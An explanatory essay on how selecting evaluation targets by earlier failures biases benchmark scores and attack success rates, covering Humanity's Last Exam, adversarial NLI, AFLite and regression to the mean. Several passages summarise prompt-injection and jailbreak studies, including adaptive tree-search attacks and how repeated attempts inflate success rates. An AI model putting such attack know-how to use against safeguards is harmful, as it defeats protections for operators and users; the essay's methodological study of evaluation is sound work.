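# Selecting evaluation targets because existing attacks or models fail on them, and the bias this creates

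## What it means to select a target by failure, and why evaluators do it

Researchers often select evaluation targets by failure, meaning they include a target because an earlier model or attack failed on it. They might add a question to an exam because existing models get it wrong, or a model to a security study because existing attacks do not break it. There are good reasons for this practice, but it makes every later score depend on the earlier result, and a reader who overlooks this will misread the score.

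*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is meant to be the final broad academic exam for language models. Nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed questions, including one that asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. Several leading models tried each question first, and only questions they failed went on to human reviewers. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse, on average, than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions stumped the models, and 2,500 made the final exam. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% on it and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues point out that such low scores are "partially by design".

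The security case concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares such attacks on two models, Qwen3.6-35B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, chosen partly because they resist the standard attacks better than the older models on which researchers test most defences. The fixed attack text that comes with AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, succeeded against Qwen in 10.4% of scenarios and against Haiku in 4.1%, so both looked fairly resistant. Stronger attacks, which compose new text for each scenario, succeeded against Qwen in up to 84.1% of scenarios and against Haiku in up to 6.2% (six of 97 scenarios, compared with four for the fixed text). Qwen's resistance to the fixed text was therefore almost no guide to how it would do against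 stronger attacks, though Haiku's resistance largely held against the ones tested.

### The basic terms

An evaluation target is whatever the evaluator tests: a question, an input, a model, or a model with a defence around it. The baseline is the existing model, method or attack that a new one is compared with. An adversary model is a model whose errors determine which items enter a test set, like the models that screened questions for Humanity's Last Exam.

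An attack is an input, or a procedure for producing inputs, designed to make a system do something its operators do not want. A defence is anything built to prevent that. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defence needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, there is no way to decide what counts as breaking the defence.

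A static attack is a fixed set of inputs prepared without regard to the defence being tested. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that defence, and on current models it succeeds much more often. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran both kinds against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Static disguises, such as encoding a harmful request or wrapping it in a role-play template, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A tree search, in which an attacking model keeps revising its prompt based on the target's replies, succeeded in 8.5% and 5.0%. These rates are not a per-prompt comparison, because one search attempt contains many prompts. The gap remains when successes are counted by request, however, since the 80 static successes against Opus 4.8 cover at most about 1% of the 7,826 harmful requests.

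That change of denominator matters for every figure of this type. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of target behaviours, on which an attack achieves its goal, and the two shares can differ enormously. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that published rates usually count goals, and that studies differ in how many attempts they allow before they call a goal unmet. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

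1 − (1 − p)^K

so an attack that works 1% of the time scores about 60% once the attacker has 90 attempts, with no change in the attack or the model. The 84.1% against Qwen is a share of scenarios too, and the attacker had 41 attempts at each. The same attack broke 42.6% of scenarios at its first attempt, so the extra tries account for only part of the distance from the fixed text's 10.4%.

### Items, tasks and whole systems

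In Humanity's Last Exam, the selection applies to individual questions. The exam still covers more than a hundred subjects, but it leaves out the questions in each subject that the screening models could already answer.

Evaluators also select whole tasks by failure. BIG-bench is a collection of 204 tasks for language models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), BIG-Bench Hard kept 23 of them on which no language model outperformed the average human rater, after further filters for size and ease of marking. This method keeps the easy examples within a hard task, but it drops tasks that test abilities the models of the day already had. A later model that lost one of those abilities would not score lower for it.

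After models passed 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one in a similar domain. Kazemi and colleagues revised every task until two reference models, both from Google, scored below 70% on it. One of the old tasks asked for the truth value of expressions such as "(not True) or False". Making the expressions longer did not make the task harder, because the reference model evaluated the whole expression with a line of Python. Kazemi and colleagues therefore replaced the plain values with statements, in words or mathematics, that a solver must first judge true or false. The new task may well be a better test of reasoning, but its form partly reflects how one particular model solved the old one.

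Selection of whole models and defences can be deliberate, as it was for Damianakis and Psounis, who wanted hard targets, but it can also be unintentional. A team tries the known attacks on its new defence and publishes when they fail. If the attacks succeed, the team has little reason to publish, so most published defences are ones on which some set of attacks failed. A company that then picks a defence by its reported success rate selects on the same result again.

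### Which way the error runs

Suppose an adversary model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the evaluators keep the 200 it missed as the test. A newer model answers 95% of the 800 and half of the 200 correctly, so its accuracy is 86% on the original 1,000 questions and 50% on the test. The adversary model's own accuracy falls from 80% to zero. Choosing questions that one model fails makes that model look weaker than it is on the wider task. It does the same to another model whenever questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, as is normally the case.

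A system can score 0% on a test built from its own mistakes even if it makes few of them. In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman points out that the same procedure could produce a test on which a competent human scores 0%. Bowman calls the resulting habit of describing systems as worse than they are "underclaiming".

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, separate the two things that go into such a score. Overall accuracy is a weighted sum,

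accuracy = Σ p(h) · A(h)

where p(h) is the share of items at difficulty h and A(h) is the model's accuracy on items of that difficulty. Selection by failure moves weight towards the difficult end. In their illustration, an image classifier scores 77% on the original mix of pictures and 69% on a mix with more hard ones. The eight points are a net figure, since training on the harder mix had also improved the classifier on hard pictures and sometimes worsened it on easy ones. The original score is recoverable by putting the original weights back, provided that the items kept at each difficulty are a fair sample of all the items at that difficulty. Questions that somebody wrote to catch out a particular model will often not meet that condition.

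With defences the error is in the opposite direction, because accepting a defence after attacks fail on it makes it look more robust than it is, unless those attacks were already close to the best possible. Robustness is a claim about the worst case, and Carlini and colleagues note that establishing it would require showing that no attack can get past the defence. No finite set of tests can show that. A test measures only the success rate of the best attack tried, which cannot exceed that of the best possible attack. Existing attacks are seldom close to the best possible against a new defence, because people tuned them against existing defences. Carlini and colleagues warn that a team that has worked hard on a defence can easily assume it is robust once the baseline attacks fail, and re-tests of published defences have repeatedly confirmed this.

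The direction of the bias depends on the claim, however, and readers can also misread results from deliberately hard targets. Damianakis and Psounis report low rates for the fixed text partly because they sought out models that resist it. For a similar attack on the older GPT-4o-mini, they cite a rate of 30.7%, from a somewhat different set-up. Someone who took 10.4% and 4.1% as typical of current models would overestimate how well those models resist even the simplest injection.

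### Why evaluators do it anyway

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) lists accuracies for several well-known benchmarks at release and in early 2025. Accuracy rose from 6.2% to 94.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems released in 2021, and from 38.8% to 79.7% in about two years on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A question that every model answers correctly doesn't distinguish between them, so a test made mostly of such questions leaves little room to measure improvement. Phan and colleagues give this as their reason for creating a new exam, since leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, the broad academic test used until then.

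Weak targets pose the same problem for comparing attacks. If a fixed template already breaks a model in nearly every scenario, evaluators cannot use that model to tell whether another attack is better. Developers also have a practical reason to look for failures, since they learn more from a mistake their current model makes than from another correct answer. Even Bowman, who considers test sets built this way unusable for benchmarking, thinks the method is promising for collecting training data and analysing how models behave.

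Evaluators also search where a system has failed before because this takes far fewer trials than finding rare failures by random testing. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a single failure, so an evaluator who tests at random can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. Even for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests, an evaluator needs about 30,000 random requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while a service that handles a million requests a day would produce about a hundred such failures daily.

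A collection of failures found by searching does not by itself show how often a system fails. A hundred such failures could come from a system that fails once in ten requests or once in ten million.

### The population behind a claim

Whether selecting targets this way does harm depends on what the evaluator then claims. In its report AI 800-3 (2026), NIST, the US government's standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance across the broader universe of similar questions). Chouldechova and colleagues similarly treat attack success rates as estimates of a quantity in some population. To define that quantity, researchers must specify what counts as success, which distribution of harmful goals they are considering, and under what conditions the attacker works. They compare this to a drug trial, where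 the survival rate among the participants is a fact about the participants, and any claim about patients in general needs an argument that the participants resemble them.

Interpreting any result in this field therefore requires knowing which population the claim is about and whether the selected targets represent it. Selection does not undermine the claim that o1 answered 8.0% of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, because that claim is only about those questions. But the score does not show that o1 could answer only 8% of expert-level academic questions. The exam does not represent that much larger population, because its contributors were trying to defeat the models, and fewer than one logged attempt in five produced a question that did. Similarly, 10.4% is a sound figure for one fixed text against Qwen on AgentDojo, but a very poor one for prompt injection against Qwen in general.

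Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, bound how much a benchmark with the wrong mix of difficulties can misstate the performance gap between two models. They place every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and measure the average distance the benchmark's questions would have to move along it to match the mix the evaluator intended. If the gap changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the benchmark misstates it by at most L times that distance. For example, if the gap grows evenly from zero on the easiest questions to 50 percentage points on the hardest, a benchmark whose questions all sit 0.1 too high on the scale overstates the gap by 5 points.

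Sun and colleagues examined 25 popular benchmarks and found that 10 lay at least a tenth of the scale away from an even spread of difficulty. The average score on such a benchmark reflects somebody's choice of difficulty, whether or not they wrote it down. The deviation does not make the scores wrong, since Sun and colleagues use an even spread only as a default when nobody has named a population, and a benchmark may concentrate on hard questions on purpose.

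## Comparing methods on the cases where the baseline failed

Researchers who propose a new attack or training method often report its results on the cases where the baseline failed. The baseline scores zero on those cases by construction, so every success of the new method looks like a gain. Part of that gain may be luck, because the baseline might have succeeded on another try. The comparison also leaves out every case where the new method could have done worse than the baseline.

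### Regression to the mean after repeated failures

Suppose every target has a success probability p, the chance that a single attempt on it succeeds, and that these probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The baseline fails n independent attempts on a target with probability (1 − p)^n. Keeping only the targets on which it failed every time therefore favours low values of p, but some targets with a higher p get in through bad luck. The mean success probability of the selected targets is

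∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] ÷ [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

A second method identical to the baseline, run once on each selected target, would appear to raise success from 0% to 33% if the baseline had failed one trial per target, or from 0% to 8% if it had failed ten. Neither rise reflects any improvement. The baseline's 0% was partly due to chance, so a new measurement comes out less extreme.

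More attempts make the illusion larger. If the identical method gets K attempts at each target, it succeeds at least once on a share K/(n + K + 1) of them. For an even spread of success probabilities, the figures are:

| Failed baseline trials (n) | Share of targets selected | Identical method, one attempt | Identical method, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 83% |
| 3 | 25% | 20% | 71% |
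| 10 | 9% | 8% | 48% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The size of the effect depends on the assumption that success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every target had a success probability of 0.5, an identical method would score 50% on the selected targets, however often the baseline had failed on them. If every target had a probability of either 0 or 1, an identical method would score 0%, and there would be no regression to the mean. The beta distribution can describe cases between these extremes. With parameters a and b, the mean success probability of targets on which the baseline failed n times is a/(a + b + n). The even spread is the case a = b = 1.

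*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a real model, as part of a study of whether language models that train on their own answers learn to solve new problems. One statistic counts a problem as newly solved if the original model got it wrong in every sampled answer and the trained model gets it right at least once. Xu and colleagues applied this statistic to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, without training it. They sampled 128 answers to each of 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and then sampled another 128 from the same model. The model failed 25 problems in the first round. Seven of those (28%) counted as newly solved in the second, each with a single correct answer out of 128.

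Across 110 such comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the average was 17.6% and the highest value was 36.4%. An even spread of success probabilities would have given about 50%, so most of the unsolved AIME problems must have been nearly impossible for this model. The false gain was still large enough to matter, because models trained on their own answers scored between 16.7% and 36.4% on the same statistic, which is within the range for the untrained model. Models trained on a stronger model's answers scored 54.5% to 66.7%, well above that range.

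Switching off random sampling does not solve this. Xu and colleagues also twice had the untrained model give its most likely answer to each of 200 problems. Between the two runs, six answers went from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong. Much of this variation came from the way servers process many requests together. In a direct test, sending requests one at a time cut the share of changed verdicts from 8% to 2%.

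The statistic comes from *MATH-Beyond* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems chosen because popular open models were unlikely to solve them even in 1,024 attempts. It has 181 problems that at least one of those models failed, including a core of 41 that all of them failed. *MATH-Beyond* presents progress on these problems as necessarily requiring a model to go beyond its original abilities. That claim is a little too strong, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, and would then have a 64% chance of solving it in the next 1,024. The benchmark's main finding is that several models given further training by reinforcement learning made little headway on the problems. This objection doesn't weaken that finding, since regression to the mean can only have raised those models' scores.

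Attacks that researchers keep because they worked regress in the other direction, so they tend to succeed less often when rerun. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures attack success as the share of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, that work. This share can drop sharply if each prompt has to succeed on repeated runs, because some prompts passed the single run by chance. If success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, half the prompts would succeed on one run but only one in eleven would succeed on all ten of ten runs, with no change in the attack.

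### A comparison the baseline cannot win

Suppose instead that every result is perfectly repeatable. Method A succeeds on 120 of 200 cases, and method B succeeds on 100, including 40 of the 80 where A failed.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| A fails | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A is the better method overall, by 60% to 50%, but on A's 80 failures, B scores 50% and A scores 0%. Selecting B's 100 failures instead would give A 60% and B 0%. Each method scores higher on the other's failures, as will happen with any two methods that each solve something the other misses. Repeat runs would not change this, because there is no noise to average out.

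With 40 successes on the subset, B could score anywhere from 40 to 160 out of 200 overall, depending on how many of A's 120 successes it repeats. B is better overall only if it fails on fewer than 40 of those 120 cases, and the subset includes none of them.

The subset does show that B adds coverage. Using both methods succeeds on 160 cases, or 80%, compared with 60% for A alone. This matters in security because an attacker can try both attacks and see which one works. A defender who has blocked A still has to deal with B, even if B is weaker on average.

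Coverage is less useful to someone who has to choose a method before seeing the result. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reanalysed SkillsBench, a benchmark that runs coding agents with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts for particular kinds of task. Each agent had at most three runs per task in each condition. Choosing whichever condition had scored better for each agent and task seemed to gain 5.8 percentage points over always loading the skills, but it lost 1.6 points on runs that weren't used to make the choice.

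The SkillsBench data also show that selecting pairs by their baseline score can determine in advance whether the measured effect is positive or negative. In 823 of the 1,421 pairs, the agent without skills failed every run. Skills raised the score in 365 of these pairs and lowered it in none, since no score can go below zero. In another 259 pairs, the agent without skills passed every run, and skills lowered the score in 66 of them and raised it in none. Evidence that skills help has to come from all the pairs together, where the average score rose from 30% to 49%.

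*Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) gives the full table of results for a system before and after a change of deployment. Both versions succeeded on 72 of 100 items and both failed on 18. Only the old version succeeded on three, and only the new version on seven. The new version therefore scored 28% on the old version's 25 failures. The overall success rate rose from 75% to 79%, but even that is weak evidence of improvement. The two versions differ on only ten items, and ten tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as seven to three about a third of the time.

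### The ImageNet replication dispute

The best-studied example of this kind of regression comes from image classification. Researchers selected the images for high readings rather than failures, but the statistics are the same.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it, and the best one fell from 83% to 72%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They thought it unlikely that the drop came from years of tuning models to the old test set, because the ranking of the models hardly changed and each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If later models had mostly adapted to the old images,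 they should have lost more than earlier ones.

Recht and colleagues had tried to prevent that. At least ten paid online workers looked at each candidate image and said whether it showed the object on its label. The share who said yes is the image's selection frequency. Images with a high selection frequency are also easier for models. Recht and colleagues drew new images from the photo site Flickr so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original set. The match looked close, with an average of 73% for the new images and 71% for the old. When they chose the images with the highest frequencies, averaging 93%, models scored about two percentage points higher than on the original test.

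Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching itself had made the new set harder. Readings from ten workers are noisy, and ImageNet's images had already been through a quality filter, while the Flickr candidates included many poor ones. A Flickr image with a reading of 75% was therefore more likely to be a worse image whose reading was too high by chance, while an ImageNet image with the same reading was more likely to be a better one whose reading was too low.

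They compare this to matching two piles of coins, one rigged to land heads every time and one fair. If you flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads on all ten flips, their records are identical to those of the rigged coins, and only new flips would expose the difference.

In a simple version of their model, the true selection frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and ImageNet's follow one with parameters a + 1 and b. Matching on readings from n workers then produces a mixture:

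new set = n/(n + a + b) · ImageNet + (a + b)/(n + a + b) · Flickr pool

With a = b = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the new set has the quality of the unfiltered pool. More workers reduce that share but never bring it to zero. The weight on the pool, (a + b)/(n + a + b), is also the factor by which n failures reduce a target's expected success, from a/(a + b) to a/(a + b + n).

Engstrom and colleagues then measured the images again, with 40 new workers for each. The originals averaged 85.2% and the replacements 80.7%, so the replacements, which had looked two points easier by selection frequency, were almost five points harder. The new workers had passed a stricter screening, which probably explains why both averages rose, so Engstrom and colleagues also checked the effect in the 2019 data. When they repeated the selection using five workers' answers per image and held out the rest, the answers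 used for selection overstated the images' average frequency by two to three points. Using five workers instead of ten also widened the accuracy gap from 12 points to 14, as expected of a bias caused by noise.

Reweighting the new images by the new readings cut the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those readings are also noisy, and a statistical model that accounts for this cut the gap to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. On this estimate, noisy selection explains about 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The split depends on the model, which leaves out differences between individual workers. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that including them would explain more of the gap.

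The two teams disagree less than one might think from these numbers. Both find that the new images were harder, and neither finds that years of tuning had made progress on ImageNet illusory. Recht and colleagues suspected small variations in how people had labelled the images, whereas Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the difference to using one noisy measurement both to choose the images and to check the choice. Their correction also lowers the gain on the new set for each point gained on the old set from about 1.1 points to 1.01, give or take 0.09, so it no longer shows that better models lose less on new images.

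### How papers choose their targets

Some papers that propose new attacks choose resistant targets, while others choose vulnerable ones. Damianakis and Psounis sought out resistant models for their prompt injection study, but they also reported how the fixed attack text did on those models, so their baseline score is not zero by construction. Even so, a new attack has more room to improve on the baseline when the target resists the baseline attack.

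Testing on undefended models also makes attacks look stronger. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 30 papers from leading software engineering venues that proposed ways to test deep learning models. Of these, 22 studied robustness only on models with no protection against attack. Two more used weakly protected models, and the other six came out before robust models were publicly available. High success rates on unprotected models show that an attack works against a model with no defense.

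Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, found the same habit in research on black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot look inside the target model. Many of these attacks alter an image until it fools a substitute model, in the hope that it will fool the target too. LGV, one of the strongest, succeeded on 87.39% of images when the target had no defence and on 2.17% when it used a defence published in 2020. That defence was a form of adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered by an attack. The paper also lists ten theories of why such attacks carry over from one model to another. The experiments behind five of the theories used no defended target, so those five may explain only why attacks carry over between undefended models.

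Their own targets were selected because existing attacks fail on them. The targets came from the leaderboard of RobustBench, which ranks models by how well they withstand AutoAttack, a standard attack with full access to the model. Low success rates for weaker attacks on those models are to be expected, and they don't show how a typical deployed model would fare. The rates also depended on which substitute models the attacker chose. The success rate of one attack, BASES, against the most robust models rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when its substitutes included recent robust models.

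Some researchers remove the cases that no method could get right. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested ways of picking the best of 50 answers that Gemini 3 Pro had given to each question in Humanity's Last Exam. They dropped every question for which no sampled answer was right, along with those that needed images or had too few complete answers, and kept 649 of 2,477. Dropping the unsolved questions makes sense for this purpose, because every method would score zero on them and the ranking would stay the same.

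The scores themselves do change meaning. Picking an answer at random was right 52.1% of the time on the 649 questions, and FUSE, the new method, was right 54.3% of the time. Neither figure is an accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam. The selection also adds a little regression in the upward direction. A question that the model gets right 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of at least one correct answer in 50. If it passes on those 50 answers, they will show an average accuracy of 2.5%, and fresh answers would bring it back to 1%. (Regression the other way is one reason that models which screened questions for Humanity's Last Exam later scored above zero on it.)

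Dropping the hard cases is harder to justify in an attack paper, because the success rate should count targets that resist. *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 87.72% of attempted attacks in one experiment, and 97.24% after excluding malware samples that the attack could not improve. The difference implies that about one sample in ten was excluded. In another experiment the rate rose from 69.88% to as much as 97%, which would mean excluding more than a quarter of the samples. The paper gives both rates, so readers can use the lower one.

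### Corrections

The simplest protection against regression to the mean is to use the old trials only to select targets, then run both methods again on those targets. Under the even spread of success rates, the baseline and an identical rival would both be expected to score 33% on new runs against targets where the baseline had failed its one trial, so the false gain disappears. Comparing the new method's fresh result with the baseline's old zero keeps the whole bias.

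If new runs are too expensive, evaluators can split the ones they have, using one part to select cases and the other to measure the effect. Zhang and Long did this for the SkillsBench pairs with at least two runs per condition, setting aside one run from each condition and averaging over 2,000 random splits. Among pairs where the agent already did well without skills, adding skills seemed to lower performance by 16.1 points on the runs used for selection. On the runs set aside, the drop was 0.5 points, indistinguishable from zero.

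Splitting can also show that an effect is partly real. Pairs selected because skills seemed to hurt lost 56.2 points on the selection runs and 9.9 points on the others (95% interval 2.7 to 16.8). The 9.9-point loss might come from the skills or from something else that affected several runs in the same condition, such as a server fault.

Another useful check is to run the analysis on data with no real effect. Zhang and Long tested a rule that loads skills only if the agent scores below 80% without them. It seemed to gain 2.9 points over always loading skills. They then shuffled the labels "with skills" and "without skills" among the runs of each pair, which removes any real effect, and the rule seemed to gain 4.5 points. On runs that weren't used to decide whether to load skills, it gained 0.1 points. The apparent gain came from chance. If an agent passes 70% of the time with or without skills,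 it has a 34% chance of passing three runs out of three. When that happens, the rule leaves skills off and records a score of 100%, although the agent's true pass rate is 70%. Averaged over all outcomes, this produces a false gain of about ten points.

Xu and colleagues show that a single check of this sort can mislead. Requiring two correct answers instead of one removed all seven false gains in their first comparison of the untrained model with itself, but across all 110 comparisons, 5.8% of the unsolved problems still counted as newly solved. They eventually combined eleven evaluations of the untrained model, or 1,408 answers per problem, and tested whether the trained model solved each problem more often than chance would explain. This test gave no false detections in eleven trials on the untrained model. By this test, learning from a stronger model improved performance on 8 to 11 of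 the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times, while learning from its own answers improved performance on at most two. On the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the numbers were too small to separate the methods.

Both methods also need the same number of attempts. In the earlier table, a method identical to the baseline would score 83% if it had ten tries at each target that the baseline failed once. Extra tries also add grading errors. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an automatic judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed responses as successes would credit an attack that never works with about 39.5% of its goals after 50 tries at each. A baseline with one try per goal would get 1% from the same judge. Grading errors can reverse the ranking of two attacks if the judge makes more of them on one attack's responses.

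Fresh runs and equal budgets don't fix the problem in the 200-case example. Rerunning A and B on A's 80 failures would again give 0% and 50%, because those cases are hard for A in particular. The remedy is to report the full two-by-two table, including both the cases the new method lost and those it gained, or to compare the methods on a set that wasn't selected by result. If that set is too large to run in full, a rule that ignores the results can select a smaller one. *InstructReplay* (2026) uses a hash function to turn each question's identifier into an arbitrary but repeatable number, then keeps the questions with the lowest numbers. For MMLU, it keeps five questions from each of the 57 subjects, so every subject stays in the test.

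Sometimes the failures are the cases of interest, as when a method is meant to repair faulty work. *RINI* (2026) compares three ways of revising research proposals and reports results on 240 originals whose stated contribution needed revision, as well as on the full 360. It scores all three methods on the same 240. This was necessary because the evaluation judged each original again alongside each method's revision, and the judgments made alongside two of the methods differed for 52 of the 360 originals. Scoring each method only on the originals judged faulty in its own evaluation would have tested the methods on different sets of cases.

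## Filtering test questions against a particular model

A comparison on the baseline's failures usually affects only one paper. If evaluators build a whole test set from one model's failures, everyone who uses the test afterwards is also comparing models on those failures, whether or not they know which model it was. Two common methods produce such failure-selected tests. In adversarial filtering, a program removes the questions that an adversary model answers correctly from an existing dataset. In adversarial data collection, people write new questions until the adversary model gets one wrong. Both methods make a test harder for nearly every model, but they tend to lower the scores of the adversary model and its close relatives the most, which can change which model scores highest.

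### From SWAG to AFLite

SWAG, a 2018 set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, was an early example in language research. A text generator produced the wrong answers, and a model called the adversary filtered out the easy ones. HellaSwag was built the same way a year later with stronger adversaries. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) lists three drawbacks of this approach: dataset builders need a way to generate the wrong answers, they have to retrain the adversary in every round, and a model may learn to spot machine-written text instead of answering the question.

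WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, introduced AFLite, a method that takes less computation and only removes questions, without generating new ones. Le Bras and colleagues then developed a theory for AFLite and applied it to several well-known datasets. One was SNLI, which has about 550,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. They used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, as the adversary.

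1. They trained RoBERTa on a random tenth of the pairs and set that tenth aside. They then ran every other pair through the model once and stored the numbers from its last layer before the output. These fixed representations stood in for the sentences from then on.
2. They split the pairs at random, trained a simple linear classifier on the representations of 50,000 of them, and used it to predict the labels of the rest. They did this for 64 random splits.
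3. They gave each pair a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were correct. A pair that sat out of training 60 times and got the right label 51 times would score 0.85.
4. They removed the 10,000 pairs with the highest scores, but never a pair that scored below 0.75.
5. They went back to step 2 with the remaining pairs, and stopped once fewer than 10,000 of them reached 0.75. (A minimum size for the dataset can also end the process.)

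The classifiers can be weak because RoBERTa has already done the difficult part. If a linear classifier keeps getting a pair right, the label must be easy to read off from what RoBERTa computed. Ideally, AFLite would find the subset S with the lowest average predictability,

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ p(i)

where p(i) is the expected accuracy on pair i of a classifier trained without it. The number of possible subsets is far too large to search, so AFLite removes the most predictable pairs a slice at a time. The repetition makes a difference. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of pairs in one pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on what was left, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

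"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" argues that the sentence pairs it removes from SNLI are mostly easy because of patterns that the people who wrote the hypotheses left in their wording. A RoBERTa model that sees only the hypothesis gets 72.0% right, when guessing would get about a third. High scores on SNLI therefore overstate how well models understand the relation between the premise and the hypothesis. After filtering, the hypothesis-only model fell to 48.5%, and RoBERTa with both sentences fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The smaller training set explains little of that second drop, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% when trained on a random subset of the same size.

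In a toy experiment, Le Bras and colleagues planted an artificial cue in 75% of the data points. Filtering the data with AFLite cut the accuracy of a linear classifier that depended on the cue from 83.5% to 50.7%. The accuracy of a more flexible classifier, which could learn the real pattern, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

This is good evidence that AFLite removes spurious cues, but it doesn't show that AFLite removes only those. The predictability score depends on how often the classifiers are right, not on why. For example, AFLite removed an SNLI pair whose premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and whose hypothesis is "A man smiles". The label is easy to predict because the entailment is obvious. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues accept that the method may discard some questions that are simply easy.

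### Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used people to find examples that a model got wrong on the same task, natural language inference. Online workers were given a short passage and a target label, and were asked to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would misjudge. They saw the model's prediction at once and could try again, up to five times per passage in the first round and ten times in later ones. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That follows from the passage, but the model judged that the passage neither supported nor contradicted it.

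Whenever the model got an example wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third broke any tie. The test sets contain only examples that the model got wrong and whose labels the checkers confirmed. Such examples made up 18.3% of those that workers wrote in the first round, and between 8% and 9% in the second and third.

The adversary model was BERT in the first round and RoBERTa, which came out a year later, in the second and third. Each of the later rounds used a group of RoBERTa models that differed only in their random starting points, with one picked at random for each attempt. Nie and colleagues trained the second-round models on examples from the first round, and the third-round models on examples from both earlier rounds.

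They then tested BERT and RoBERTa models trained only on SNLI and MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. The three labels are balanced, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | MNLI | Round 1 (adversary: BERT) | Round 2 (adversary: RoBERTa) | Round 3 (adversary: RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

BERT's score is zero by construction, because the workers had to fool this same trained model. The other two rounds, which used RoBERTa models as adversaries, are more informative. RoBERTa beats BERT by four points on MNLI but does worse than BERT on both of these rounds. The RoBERTa model in the table wasn't one of the adversaries and had seen less training data, but it shared enough of their mistakes to score well below chance, which can happen only if the questions systematically lead it to wrong answers.

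Training on all the available data, including the examples from all three rounds, narrowed the deficit but did not remove the pattern. RoBERTa then beat BERT by 16.4 points on the first round but by less than one point on each of the others. XLNet, which never served as an adversary, beat both models on the second and third rounds, although it trailed RoBERTa on MNLI. Nie and colleagues concluded that the three models have different weaknesses.

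### ImageNet-A

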